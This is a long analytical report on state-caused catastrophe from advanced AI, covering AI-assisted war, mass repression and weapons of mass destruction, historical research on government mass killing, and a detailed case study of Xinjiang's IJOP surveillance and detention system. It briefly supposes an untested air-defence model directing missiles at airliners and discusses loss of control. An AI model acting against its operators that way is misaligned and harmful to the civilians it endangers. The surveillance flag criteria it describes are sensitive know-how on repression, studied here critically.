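# State-caused catastrophe from advanced AI

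## What state-caused catastrophe means

State-caused catastrophe from advanced AI is mass harm that a government causes through its own use of artificial intelligence. The government may intend the harm, accept it in pursuit of another goal, or cause it by accident. Such catastrophes include wars that begin or widen because of AI systems, repression of whole populations, and the use of weapons of mass destruction that a state builds or launches with AI's help. "Advanced AI" means mainly large language models and the agents that run on them, but part of the evidence comes from narrower software that governments were using to recognise faces, score suspects and suggest targets before those models spread.

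Most research on AI catastrophe concerns causes other than states. Some of it covers terrorists and criminals who might get expert help from a chatbot, and some covers misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, Critch and Russell (2023) remarked that most papers on such risks had focused on the misalignment of a single advanced system. Governments tend to appear in this literature as future regulators of the danger.

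The same habit appears in law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. AGORA's archived copy of the Act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes "lawful activity of the federal government" in a short list of things that do not count as catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists that exemption among the amendments. Legislators may have added it only because a US state can do little to regulate federal agencies. Still, a lawful US military operation that killed thousands of people with a frontier model's help would fall outside the definition.

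### Who counts as the cause

Critch and Russell classify harms with a series of yes-or-no questions. Is some unified group accountable for creating the AI? Did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? Did they expect a substantial risk? Did they intend harm? Were they acting for a government? If all five answers are yes, the harm is "state weaponization", which covers war, civil war and law enforcement. If only the last answer is no, it is criminal weaponization.

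This scheme separates states from terrorists well enough, but it fits state-caused catastrophe badly. First, its state branch covers only intended harm. An army that foresaw thousands of civilian deaths and went ahead anyway would fall under "willful indifference", beside companies that pollute, and an army that blundered would fall under "worse than expected". State-caused catastrophe includes all of these, because in each case the same institutions could have prevented the harm. Second, the scheme's questions concern the AI's creators, but private companies make most military AI, as Garcia points out in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025). This report goes by which government used the system. By that rule, hired hackers count when they act on a government's orders, but thieves who steal a pathogen from a state laboratory do not, even though the laboratory is part of the explanation.

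State-caused catastrophe is harder to distinguish from misalignment. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, separates the two by whose decisions were the main cause, and excludes any disaster in which the AI clearly works against its operators. But if an air-defence command installs a model its own testers have not cleared, and the model directs missiles at airliners, the case is hard to classify because nobody wanted that outcome but somebody decided to skip the tests.

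In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, an Apollo Research study of loss of control over AI, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect more such cases. They think economic and strategic pressure will push AI into higher-stakes uses, including in defence. They also think much of the danger comes from where people deploy a model, what it can reach and what they authorise it to do. When a state uses the model, it makes those choices. So the airliner disaster is both a failure of the AI and a state-caused one, and it belongs to the subject if officials had reason to know that the system was unreliable and gave it the power to do mass harm anyway.

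### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Legislators and researchers set very different thresholds for catastrophe. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. One AI developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, counted ten million deaths as a global catastrophe and ten thousand as too few, but did not specify where between them the threshold lies. A forecasting tournament that the economist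 Ezra Karger describes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* used a higher threshold, the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years.

The definition of catastrophe affects the probabilities that people report. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 experts estimated the chance of an outcome involving more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. For 2025 to 2030, without new safeguards, they put that chance at 21% from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks and 18% from the centralisation of power. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the estimates fell to 12% and 11%.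 Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold near 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, and Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their more lenient definition. Their 21% figure includes cyberattacks that meet only the financial threshold and harm caused by actors other than governments, so it is not an estimate of the chance that a state will cause a million deaths.

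Here a catastrophe means at least one million deaths, the human part of the Delphi threshold. Governments caused that many deaths several times in the twentieth century without AI, so catastrophes of this size are realistic but rare. The Delphi threshold can also be met by financial losses, which this report excludes because a market crash could be enough. Counting deaths is a poor measure of repression that imprisons far more people than it kills. Saeri and colleagues had a level for "authoritarian lock-in" but doubted that it was equivalent to their death toll, and it seems better to report the number of people detained than to convert it into deaths.

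*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Washington think tank CNAS, instead grades a crisis by how far it strains a state's ability to respond. This works for earthquakes and terrorist attacks, but works poorly when the state is causing the harm and does not want to respond.

Several of the cases that follow involve far fewer than a million deaths. They are evidence of how officials come to trust a system or how a safeguard disappears, but they do not show that catastrophe is near.

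### Three routes, and what states bring to them

Martin ranks war as the biggest threat among the routes to state-caused catastrophe, with high severity and moderate plausibility, because wars have long been the way new technologies turn destructive. Martin admits that these scores are first impressions. One of the two main forms AI takes in war is the decision-support system, software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to the people who formally decide. Garcia says several countries' militaries already use such systems in their operations, and worries that they leave commanders less time to think.

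Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats these weapons as a possible "on-ramp" to catastrophe, not necessarily a catastrophe in themselves, because they could cause accidents or make war more likely.

A decision-support system formally differs from an autonomous weapon because a human makes the decision. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, can weaken that distinction. An officer who approves every suggestion within seconds is nominally in the loop but is not really making the decisions. CNAS lists automation bias among the hazards of fitting AI into complex organisations.

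The second route is repression. A government can do mass harm to its own population without conquering anyone. It needs only surveillance, police and places to detain people. This could happen even if Martin is right that a permanent worldwide totalitarian order is implausible and that somewhat more authoritarianism is the likelier outcome.

The remaining route is weapons of mass destruction. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists biological weapons as the greatest concern. It also rates rogue states and terrorists as less likely to have AI that can invent new weapons, because large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China will probably control it. But rogue states and terrorists could still get such AI by stealing it or downloading a freely available model.

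Money, secrecy, legal authority and armed forces set a state apart from other actors on every route to catastrophe. A state also employs the police, from whom a terrorist cell would have to hide. The AI strategy that the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued on 9 January 2026 illustrates the scale of a state's resources. The department planned to draw on hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in AI, and some of its projects are described in classified annexes. Its chief AI office may order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose. The strategy also gives three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models.

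These advantages change what AI adds. Anterola and colleagues model the expected harm from one kind of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. AI's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. The harm follows from uplift, the added ability that AI gives an actor beyond what it could do with other tools. They built the model for cybercrime and biological misuse, where much of the worry is that AI raises P for people who would otherwise fail. A major state often succeeds without AI. For a state the larger effect may be on N, the number of people it can watch or places it can strike in a day. The subtraction is also harder, because there are few states, each with its own history, and nobody can observe the same war without the software.

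### Threat, and the capacity to govern

A government's threat environment consists of the dangers it faces, or believes it faces, from rival states, armed groups and its own population. A change in what a government believes is therefore enough to change its threat environment. For example, 80,000 Hours cites a finding by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that an AI arms race could destabilise nuclear deterrence before anyone deploys the technology, because one state's belief that its opponent has a new capability can upset the balance.

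This stems from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even when no state is aggressive. Secrecy makes the problem worse. Garcia notes that states guard their military AI so closely that others cannot judge their intentions and so assume the worst.

Governance capacity is the ability of institutions to keep state use of AI safe and lawful. It differs from what political scientists call state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its own policies, which a repressive government with an efficient secret police can have. Governance capacity has three parts. Competence is a state's ability to understand, test and supervise the AI systems it uses. Constraint is the power of courts, legislatures, officials, soldiers, firms or the public to stop a government. Coordination is the ability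 of states to agree on limits and to check that others keep them. Coordination currently looks the weakest of the three. Garcia reports that over 50 states have endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI, and that none would face a penalty for breaking it.

A state can also lose capacity while its institutions stay the same. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. The spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could each make restraint impossible, and Barnett thinks governments may not notice when it becomes too late.

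Governance can be weak because a state lacks competence or because it lacks constraints, and the difference matters. Imagine a country whose interior ministry employs the best engineers in its region. They build a system that identifies protest organisers from phone records, test it carefully and bring its error rate below one per cent. The president orders the police to detain everyone on the list. No court will hear a complaint and no newspaper can report an arrest. This state is highly competent but almost unconstrained, and the low error rate makes matters worse because the police find exactly the people they want. Most observers would call this weak governance. They would say the same of a democracy with independent courts whose army buys targeting software that nobody in the defence ministry knows how to test. More engineers would make the democracy's army safer, but they would help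 the interior ministry detain more people.

### The causal claim and its rival

The claim is that state-caused catastrophe becomes more likely when a government feels gravely threatened and the institutions that should supervise or restrain it are weak. On this view, danger makes officials value speed more, because a rival may develop advanced AI first, and secrecy more, because any outside reviewer may leak. Testing, legal review and legislative hearings take time or risk exposing secrets, so officials cut or bypass them.

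AI increases what a few people can do. Watching a city used to take thousands of informers and clerks, any of whom might stall, refuse or leak information. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power stays dispersed partly because states need people's labour and consent, and that AI weakens this check as it replaces people. With fewer people able to stop it, an error or abuse can spread through the whole system, which may include every unit that runs the same model.

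The Pentagon's strategy sets out the early part of this chain in unusually plain language. The Secretary of War called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objected that the department would measure success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability. That is mostly fair, though the Secretary also asked for measures of "mission impact". The memo is evidence of intentions, but it does not establish that anyone skipped a particular test.

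CNAS made a similar argument in 2024, when it judged AI catastrophes especially likely to originate in China because of the Communist Party's haste, its record of mishandling crises and its censorship of accidents. The American memo makes it harder to treat haste as a Chinese trait, but the American government is still much less free than China's to censor accidents.

There is also a reasonable case that a state in real danger will be careful with military AI. Weapons that fail or hit its own troops would put it in more danger, since its rival is waiting to exploit any mistake. Capable states also have the staff to test what they buy and legislatures that insist on it. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* records that both armed services committees in Congress, in their versions of the 2026 defence bill, told the Secretary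 to develop AI governance frameworks and set up teams to oversee and assess models. Another part of the government was removing such checks at the same time.

AI may also make force less destructive. Garcia reports that supporters of decision-support systems expect better targeting and fewer casualties. 80,000 Hours says AI could help states detect nuclear launches more reliably, with fewer false alarms, and make agreements that each side can verify. The organization is uncertain overall whether AI will substantially raise the risk of war in the short term.

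The argument from precision is strong for people an army does not want to kill, but it does not apply to people a government wants to kill or lock up. Even in a lawful war, an army that finds targets ten times as fast can use that speed to strike more carefully or to strike more often. Its orders and overseers determine which, so the benefit of precision also depends on constraint.

The argument from caution is harder to answer in general terms, because threats and weak checks on government are not independent of each other. Some governments exaggerate a danger to get rid of courts and journalists they already disliked, so the wish to remove the check came before the threat. Cases in which a frightened government kept its checks are more useful than another example of a frightened dictatorship. An estimate of what would have happened without AI is also more useful, because a police state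 that would have filled its prisons anyway is poor evidence that the software mattered.

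## What past mass killing by governments shows

Governments killed people on an enormous scale long before they had AI, so researchers can use the historical record to test the claim about threat and weak institutions without AI as a confounding factor. The American political scientist Rudolph Rummel spent years counting these deaths and coined the word "democide" for the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents acting on official policy. The term covers genocide, political murder, deaths in labour camps and deliberate famines, but not the deaths of soldiers in battle or of civilians in attacks aimed at military targets. Rummel's first total, for 1900 to 1986, was 169,198,000 deaths, about six times the number of soldiers who died in the century's wars. He later raised it to 262 million, after increasing his figure for colonial rule and deciding that China's government had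 intended the famine of 1959–61.

Rummel (1998), in *Statistics of Democide*, attributed mass killing by governments to their power. He argued that the best predictor of such killing is how totalitarian a regime is, meaning how completely it controls social and economic life and how arbitrarily its leaders can rule. He expected elections to restrain killing at home far better than killing abroad, because democracies at war let their armies and intelligence services work in secret.

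Rummel's totals are much less certain than their precision suggests. Harff, a political scientist who has compiled her own list of genocides, complained that his figures were nearly always "skewed in the direction of the highest guesses". For Cambodia, a country of about seven million people, Rummel estimated more than three million victims. Harff's own estimate was initially 1.9 to 3 million, but she lowered it after reading a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. She also defended Rummel, arguing that nobody can collect exact figures for the whole world and that finding patterns does not require them. That defence is sound for comparisons between regimes, but not for the grand total, which Rummel raised by some 93 million deaths after changing his mind twice.

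Harff also thought Rummel's explanation incomplete, and called a regime's power "a permissive condition, not a root cause". Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. She wrote that she knew of no test Rummel had made of his own thesis, though *Statistics of Democide* reports a series of them. Still, she was right that unchecked power alone cannot explain why some dictatorships kill on a vast scale and others do not.

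### Fear of losing

Some governments commit mass killing partly because they think they are about to lose a war. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) compared all 147 wars from 1945 to 2000 and found that mass killing, the intentional killing of large numbers of noncombatants, was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other kinds. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when local people actively supported the insurgents or when the insurgents posed a major military threat to the regime. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly but often depend on civilians for supplies, so a government that cannot catch the fighters has a strong incentive to attack the villages that feed them.

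Chae (2025) notes in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that researchers disagree about whether guerrilla wars produce more mass violence than conventional ones. The finding about threat, which matters more here, does not depend on that comparison because it concerns differences among guerrilla wars.

Wars between states put governments under similar pressure. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, analysed such wars from 1816 to 2003 and found support for two explanations of why states target civilians. The first is desperation, where a state attacks the enemy's population to keep fighting while limiting its own losses, and in the hope that the enemy will give up. Downes's example is Britain's starvation blockade of Germany in the First World War. The second is conquest, where an army that wants to annex territory gets rid of the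 people living there because they might endanger its position now or rebel later. Conquest fits the causal claim less well, because a state can want its neighbour's land without being in danger.

Britain had an elected parliament throughout the blockade. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes argues that democracies have been especially likely to target civilians when desperate. Civilians died in the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but the attacks were not aimed at them. Downes attributes this restraint to quick victories over much weaker enemies, and doubts that it would necessarily last in a war against a stronger one.

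*No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust* (Harff 2003) describes how the JVP, a Marxist movement in Sri Lanka, came close to military victory in mid-1989 and refused to negotiate. The government had authorised death squads of soldiers and police in September 1988 but had made little use of them. In July 1989 it gave the military a free hand, and the squads hunted young men across the poor rural areas where most JVP supporters lived. By January 1990 the movement had been defeated and between 13,000 and 30,000 people had died. Most of the victims belonged to the Sinhalese majority, whose votes the government needed, but elections gave them little protection once its leaders thought they might lose power altogether.

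### What holds governments back

Most governments in serious trouble do not commit mass murder. To find out what distinguishes those that do, Harff studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Thirty-five led to genocide or "politicide", her word for the mass murder of political opponents. She set no minimum death toll, and counted the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran as genocide. She used logistic regression to estimate how conditions one year earlier changed the odds that mass murder would begin.

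| Condition one year earlier | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Autocracy, compared with full or partial democracy | 3.50 |
| An earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.39 |
| Low trade relative to the size of the economy | 2.58 |
| A ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
| A ruling elite whose ideology excludes some groups | 2.55 |
| Severe political upheaval over the previous 15 years | 1.70 |

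A country in crisis had about a 3% chance of genocide or politicide with none of these conditions and a 90% chance with all six. For a country with severe upheaval and little trade, the chance was 11% if it was at least partly democratic and 30% if it was an autocracy. This comparison is the most useful one for the causal claim, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap (4–27% and 16–50%). Logistic regression also has compounding risks built in, so the result is better evidence that threat and weak constraint are separate causes than that each makes the other worse.

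Upheaval is the model's closest measure of threat, and it has the smallest effect. But every country in the sample was already in crisis, which weakens this as evidence against the claim. Harff gives two reasons why upheaval should matter. Frightened leaders accept extreme measures, and disorder gives leaders an opportunity to destroy groups that might challenge them later. Her measure cannot separate the two.

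The effect of autocracy is consistent with the idea that elections and legislatures deter leaders from mass murder. The democracy index combines elections with other limits on leaders, so it cannot be used to isolate the effect of courts. It can also be out of date by the time the killing starts. The model missed Chile in 1973 and the Philippines in 1972 because both had been democracies a year earlier. The killing followed after Pinochet overthrew Chile's elected government and Marcos declared martial law.

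Trade may restrain governments because leaders of isolated countries expect to get away with more. It may also be a sign of a government that already respects the law. When Harff replaced trade with membership in international organisations, the effect disappeared. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) studied interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and also found no evidence that signing the Hague or Geneva Conventions protected civilians from deliberate attack. This is discouraging for coordination on military AI, at least where states make promises that nobody checks.

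Soldiers' refusals to obey orders are harder to study, because a massacre that never happened leaves few records. Harff's model has no measure of refusal, and she lacked the data to test the effect of militias and security agencies that operate with few restraints. Governments can use such groups to get around reluctant troops. Chae cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which warned that a recent fall in killings by government forces may only mean that governments were handing "dirty tasks" to militias. Using machines in place of people who could refuse would be another way to avoid refusals.

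Harff's model explains past cases better than it predicts new ones. On the cases she used to build it, the model correctly classified 26 of the 35 genocides and politicides but also produced 25 false alarms. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned*, re-examined it with more than ten years of new data and concluded that, without adjustments, it gave no usable forecast. Hazlett also cast doubt on two of the six warning signs, earlier genocide and minority rule, but neither is central to the claim about threat and constraint.

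Another gap is colonial violence. Harff left out Angola in 1961–62 because it was then a colony, and Downes's statistics cover wars between states. *Civilized Barbarism*, a newer article in *International Organization*, introduces data on 193 colonial wars from 1816 to 2003. It suggests that settlers may have made these wars worse by hardening racial attitudes and fighting over land and labour. Several colonial powers held elections at home, but their colonial subjects could seldom vote in them. A legislature that protects the citizens who elect it may do nothing for foreigners.

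### Why strong armies can be better or worse

Some atrocities happen because a state is too weak to control its own soldiers. Chae begins with Somalia in 2008, where a collapsing transitional government shelled residential areas and its troops raped and murdered civilians. A weak army may take its supplies from civilians, fail to tell them apart from rebels, or lose control of soldiers with private grudges.

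Better weapons and firmer command do not protect civilians from a government that is willing to kill them. In 2009, in the last months of its war against Tamil separatists, Sri Lanka had a far stronger army than Somalia, spending about $151,000 per soldier compared with $2,000. Yet government forces repeatedly attacked civilian areas. In one bombardment near a no-fire zone, where the government had allegedly told people to gather, they killed or wounded 430 Tamil civilians.

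To see which effect dominates, Chae examined whether government forces deliberately killed at least 25 civilians in a given year, using conflicts between 60 governments and 195 rebel groups from 1990 to 2011. Chae measured military capacity by combining the number of soldiers, total military spending and spending per soldier. Capacity appeared to make no difference until Chae let its effect vary with the type of regime. Raising capacity from the average to one standard deviation above it then increased the probability of such killing by 28 percentage points in a full autocracy and by 10 points in a regime halfway between autocracy and democracy, but lowered it by 9 points in a full democracy. Greater capacity reduced the probability only in countries close to full democracy.

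The effect also depended on whether the conflict involved an ethnic group shut out of political power. The same increase in capacity raised the probability by 16 points when it did and lowered it by 6 points when it did not. Chae's explanation is that leaders face few political consequences for killing people who cannot vote them out or block their decisions. These are correlations, and 25 deaths is far short of a catastrophe, but they are the best evidence here that greater capacity can make a government more dangerous when little constrains it.

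### What carries over to AI

AI can be seen as a form of state capacity. It could help commanders keep track of their own troops and tell rebels from farmers, but it could also help an unaccountable government find everyone on a list. If Chae's pattern holds, the same system would tend to save lives in one country and lead to more deaths in another. However, Chae measures capacity by soldiers and money, and AI might let a government do more with fewer soldiers, which nobody could have observed between 1990 and 2011.

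Past mass killings also give a reason to expect AI to matter less than people fear, because governments that wanted to kill on a very large scale managed it without AI. In 1994, killers in Rwanda murdered between 500,000 and a million people in about 100 days, without advanced technology. Harff's table of genocides and politicides from 1955 to 2001 has 37 entries, and in four of them the low estimate is at least a million deaths: Pakistan in 1971, Cambodia, Afghanistan and Sudan. AI may matter more by changing how many people have to cooperate, or by leading governments to attempt killings they would otherwise have thought too difficult.

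Rummel and Harff both count only intentional killing, so their work cannot show how often a government might kill by accident, for example by starting a war because of a false alarm or bombing a misidentified building. The record also provides little evidence about stable police states. Harff's sample contains only countries already in war or collapse, which excludes a calm and well-organised dictatorship that persecutes a minority. In 2003 she gave China three of her six risk factors and named the Uyghurs among the possible victims. A count of killings would largely miss the mass detention that followed in Xinjiang.

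### What experts expect

There is no comparable record of mass killing with AI, so researchers have asked experts. Saeri and colleagues ran their three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Each expert judged only risks within their own expertise, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a "total surveillance state", so experts could count an outcome as catastrophic even if nobody died.

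| Risk | Experts in this area | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| Racing between developers or states | 68 | 17% | 7% |
| Governance failure | 155 | about 14% | between 5% and 10% |

The estimate for racing falls the furthest. The experts may think ordinary policy can slow a race more easily than it can disperse power once someone has it. They may also have imagined different policies, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" safeguards brief. The risks overlap, so their percentages cannot be added together. Saeri and colleagues worry that the two groups experts hold most responsible, AI developers and governments, could weaken together. Competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage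 and gives companies a reason to lobby for looser rules.

Like the weapons figure, the other three cover more than governments. Companies could also concentrate power, for example. The panel may have been more worried than experts in general. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and people who fear AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. In an earlier tournament, forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%, but that is a different outcome over a much longer period.

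Harff's table includes four episodes with at least a million deaths in 47 years. That average rate implies about a one-in-three chance of a new one in any five-year period, though this is a crude baseline because all four began between 1971 and 1983. Against that baseline, a 21% chance of a million deaths in five years would be unremarkable for all government killing, but it is high for a single new technology. The experts' broader definition of catastrophe explains some of the difference, but the study cannot show how much.

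## Predictive policing and mass detention in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, has probably gone further than anywhere else in using software to choose whom to lock up. About 45% of its almost 26 million residents are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. From 2017 the regional government held huge numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims in guarded centres where staff tried to change their beliefs. Police found many of these people through a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP. An unknown number of detainees died, but nothing suggests a death toll near a million. The case is useful because leaked documents let us separate the software's role from that of the police and the Communist Party leadership.

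The Chinese government has never published a count of the people it detained in Xinjiang, so outsiders have had to extrapolate from interviews and leaked local figures. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* cites estimates of up to one million, out of about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In May 2019 Randall Schriver, then a senior Pentagon official, said the number was probably closer to three million. That November ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, published secret Chinese security documents as the "China Cables" and described camps large enough for a million people or more. The common estimate of a million could be well off in either direction.

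### The threat the government described

In July 2009 Uyghurs rioted in Urumqi, the regional capital, and killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese. From 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities, and there were reports of Uyghurs joining Islamic State abroad. The government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in May 2014. According to a 2019 government white paper quoted by the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), the authorities had arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices since 2014.

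The Chinese government describes the camps as "vocational education and training centres" for people who had committed minor offences or fallen under the influence of extremists. It told the *Guardian* that trainees learned Mandarin, law and a trade, and could go home regularly. It called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news", and said its measures had prevented terrorist attacks for three years.

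The attacks were real, but the wider danger is hard to measure. Human Rights Watch notes that the government controls information about violence in Xinjiang so tightly that outsiders cannot tell how much of it was linked to foreign groups. The timing also fits the official account poorly, because the deadliest attacks came in 2013 and 2014 and the mass detentions in 2017. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici, in *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020), attributed the delay to contacts between Uyghurs and militant groups abroad between those dates, which alarmed the leadership. A reply to them, *Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide?* (2020), asked whether counterterrorism was the right frame or only a disguise for the destruction of an indigenous people.

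China's leaders may have feared a separatist movement and also wanted to erase the culture they thought fed it. Xinjiang's regulation on "de-extremification" lists making religion "more Chinese" among its aims, which goes far beyond preventing bombings. The case therefore supports the claim that a sense of threat leads to repression, but it cannot show how much of the repression came from fear.

### What the platform watched

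CETC, a state-owned military contractor, built the platform. It combines data from facial-recognition cameras, devices that pick up the identifiers of nearby phones, and checkpoints where people scan their identity cards. Petrol stations record who fills which car. Officials add more data through a phone app during home visits or street stops. The app prompts them for details such as a person's blood type and the colour of their car.

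Cure53, a German security company, reverse-engineered a copy of this app for Human Rights Watch in late 2018. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could see the app's instructions to officers on what to investigate, but not how the central system ranked people.

Most of what the app treats as suspicious is legal in China. It lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. It also flags people for donating to a mosque, avoiding their neighbours or seldom using the front door. A phone that goes silent or a car driven by someone other than its registered owner can prompt an inquiry. People can also come under suspicion because of a relative, for example one who has a new phone number or has stayed abroad too long.

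Little of this looks like advanced AI. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the system seemed to run on simple conditional rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the vehicle's owner. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who checked the leaked documents for ICIJ, called the IJOP a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgment with AI. He may be right about the central system, whose workings remain largely unknown, but the code that outsiders have seen supports Human Rights Watch's description. The clearest use of AI is the facial recognition that picks people out at checkpoints. Otherwise, the platform mainly combined records so that police could act on millions of small facts previously kept in separate files.

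### From a flag to a camp

Local officers receive flags as alerts on their phones. If a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, for instance, the app shows the officer the meter readings and prompts a visit. The officer chooses a reason from a menu, such as renovation, new appliances or "no explanation", and records whether the police should investigate further. An official later told Human Rights Watch that in the platform's early days, marking someone "suspicious" at this stage was enough for the village committee and the police to take them away.

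The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), one of the China Cables, reports that from 19 to 25 June 2017 the platform sent local governments in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
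| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

News reports have sometimes described the 706 as jailed, but criminal detention is custody during an investigation, and no court had yet convicted them. Leaving aside the people whom officials could not detain, 87% of the rest lost their liberty. In Kashgar, which had two-thirds of the names, 11,165 people went to the camps, 1,033 came under surveillance and 4,156 were out of reach. Those figures add up exactly to the number flagged, so the count has no room for anyone whom an investigation cleared. (The English translation muddles some of the other prefectures' figures.)

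The Party committee told officials to base their response on the number and severity of a person's tags, and to treat people more harshly if others in their group also had tags. Some of the people officials could not reach had moved away or died. Others were civil servants or students, whom local officials found "difficult to handle". The committee called such cases "hidden dangers in hidden dangers", and Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, added a handwritten order to intensify the checks. At that week's pace, the four prefectures would have sent a million people to the camps in about fifteen months, though one week early in the campaign is a poor basis for estimating a total.

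Another of the leaked documents, a manual for running the camps, set a minimum stay of one year. Staff had to double-lock the dormitories. They also awarded detainees points for "ideological transformation" and discipline, and these points helped determine when a detainee could leave. The former detainees whom OHCHR interviewed had generally spent between two and 18 months inside, and none had known at the start how long they would be held.

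### The missing checks

China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) found no sign that either had taken part in these detentions, which police and other officials decided alone. None of OHCHR's interviewees had seen a lawyer. The wave of detentions began in April 2017, but the regional government did not amend its laws to authorise the centres until October 2018. Around that time, officials began telling detainees what they were accused of and sentencing them to prison terms, which the officials then apparently waived. This looks like an attempt to make the detentions legal after the fact.

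Officials who disagreed had reason to keep quiet. The app scored them on how well they completed their tasks, and the Strike Hard campaign also detained officials whom the Party thought disloyal. The *New York Times* reported in 2019, based on a separate leak, that county leader Wang Yongzhi had quietly released more than 7,000 people from the camps. The Party removed him from his post and prosecuted him.

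The UN had no power to stop the detentions, and its human rights office (OHCHR) published its assessment only in August 2022. OHCHR had interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom had been inside the facilities as detainees or staff, and had checked the leaked documents against other evidence. It concluded that the authorities had arbitrarily detained people on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019. According to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*, two-thirds of the former detainees described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment. OHCHR also found that the region's birth rate had fallen by 48.7% in two years and that sterilisations had risen unusually sharply.

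Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang* (2022) quotes the central finding of the UN human rights office (OHCHR), that the abuses "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". The wording is cautious, and most of the interviews for the assessment were remote. China said in a 131-page reply that the assessment ignored the harm terrorism had done. China also says the centres closed in 2019, but OHCHR pointed out that the laws behind them remain in force, according to ASIS International's *UN Investigation Finds Human Rights Violations*.

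### Would it have happened without the software?

The official who described the platform's early days to Human Rights Watch in 2019 also described arrest quotas. At first police looked for people who had shared terrorist videos or joined riots. Once they had quotas, officers began to arrest people at random, including drunkards and "people who are lazy", and accuse them of extremism. Some of OHCHR's interviewees also heard that officials had a quota to fill. ICIJ cites reports that police in some southern villages had orders to detain nearly 40% of the adults, a figure that software looking for unusual behaviour would not produce by itself.

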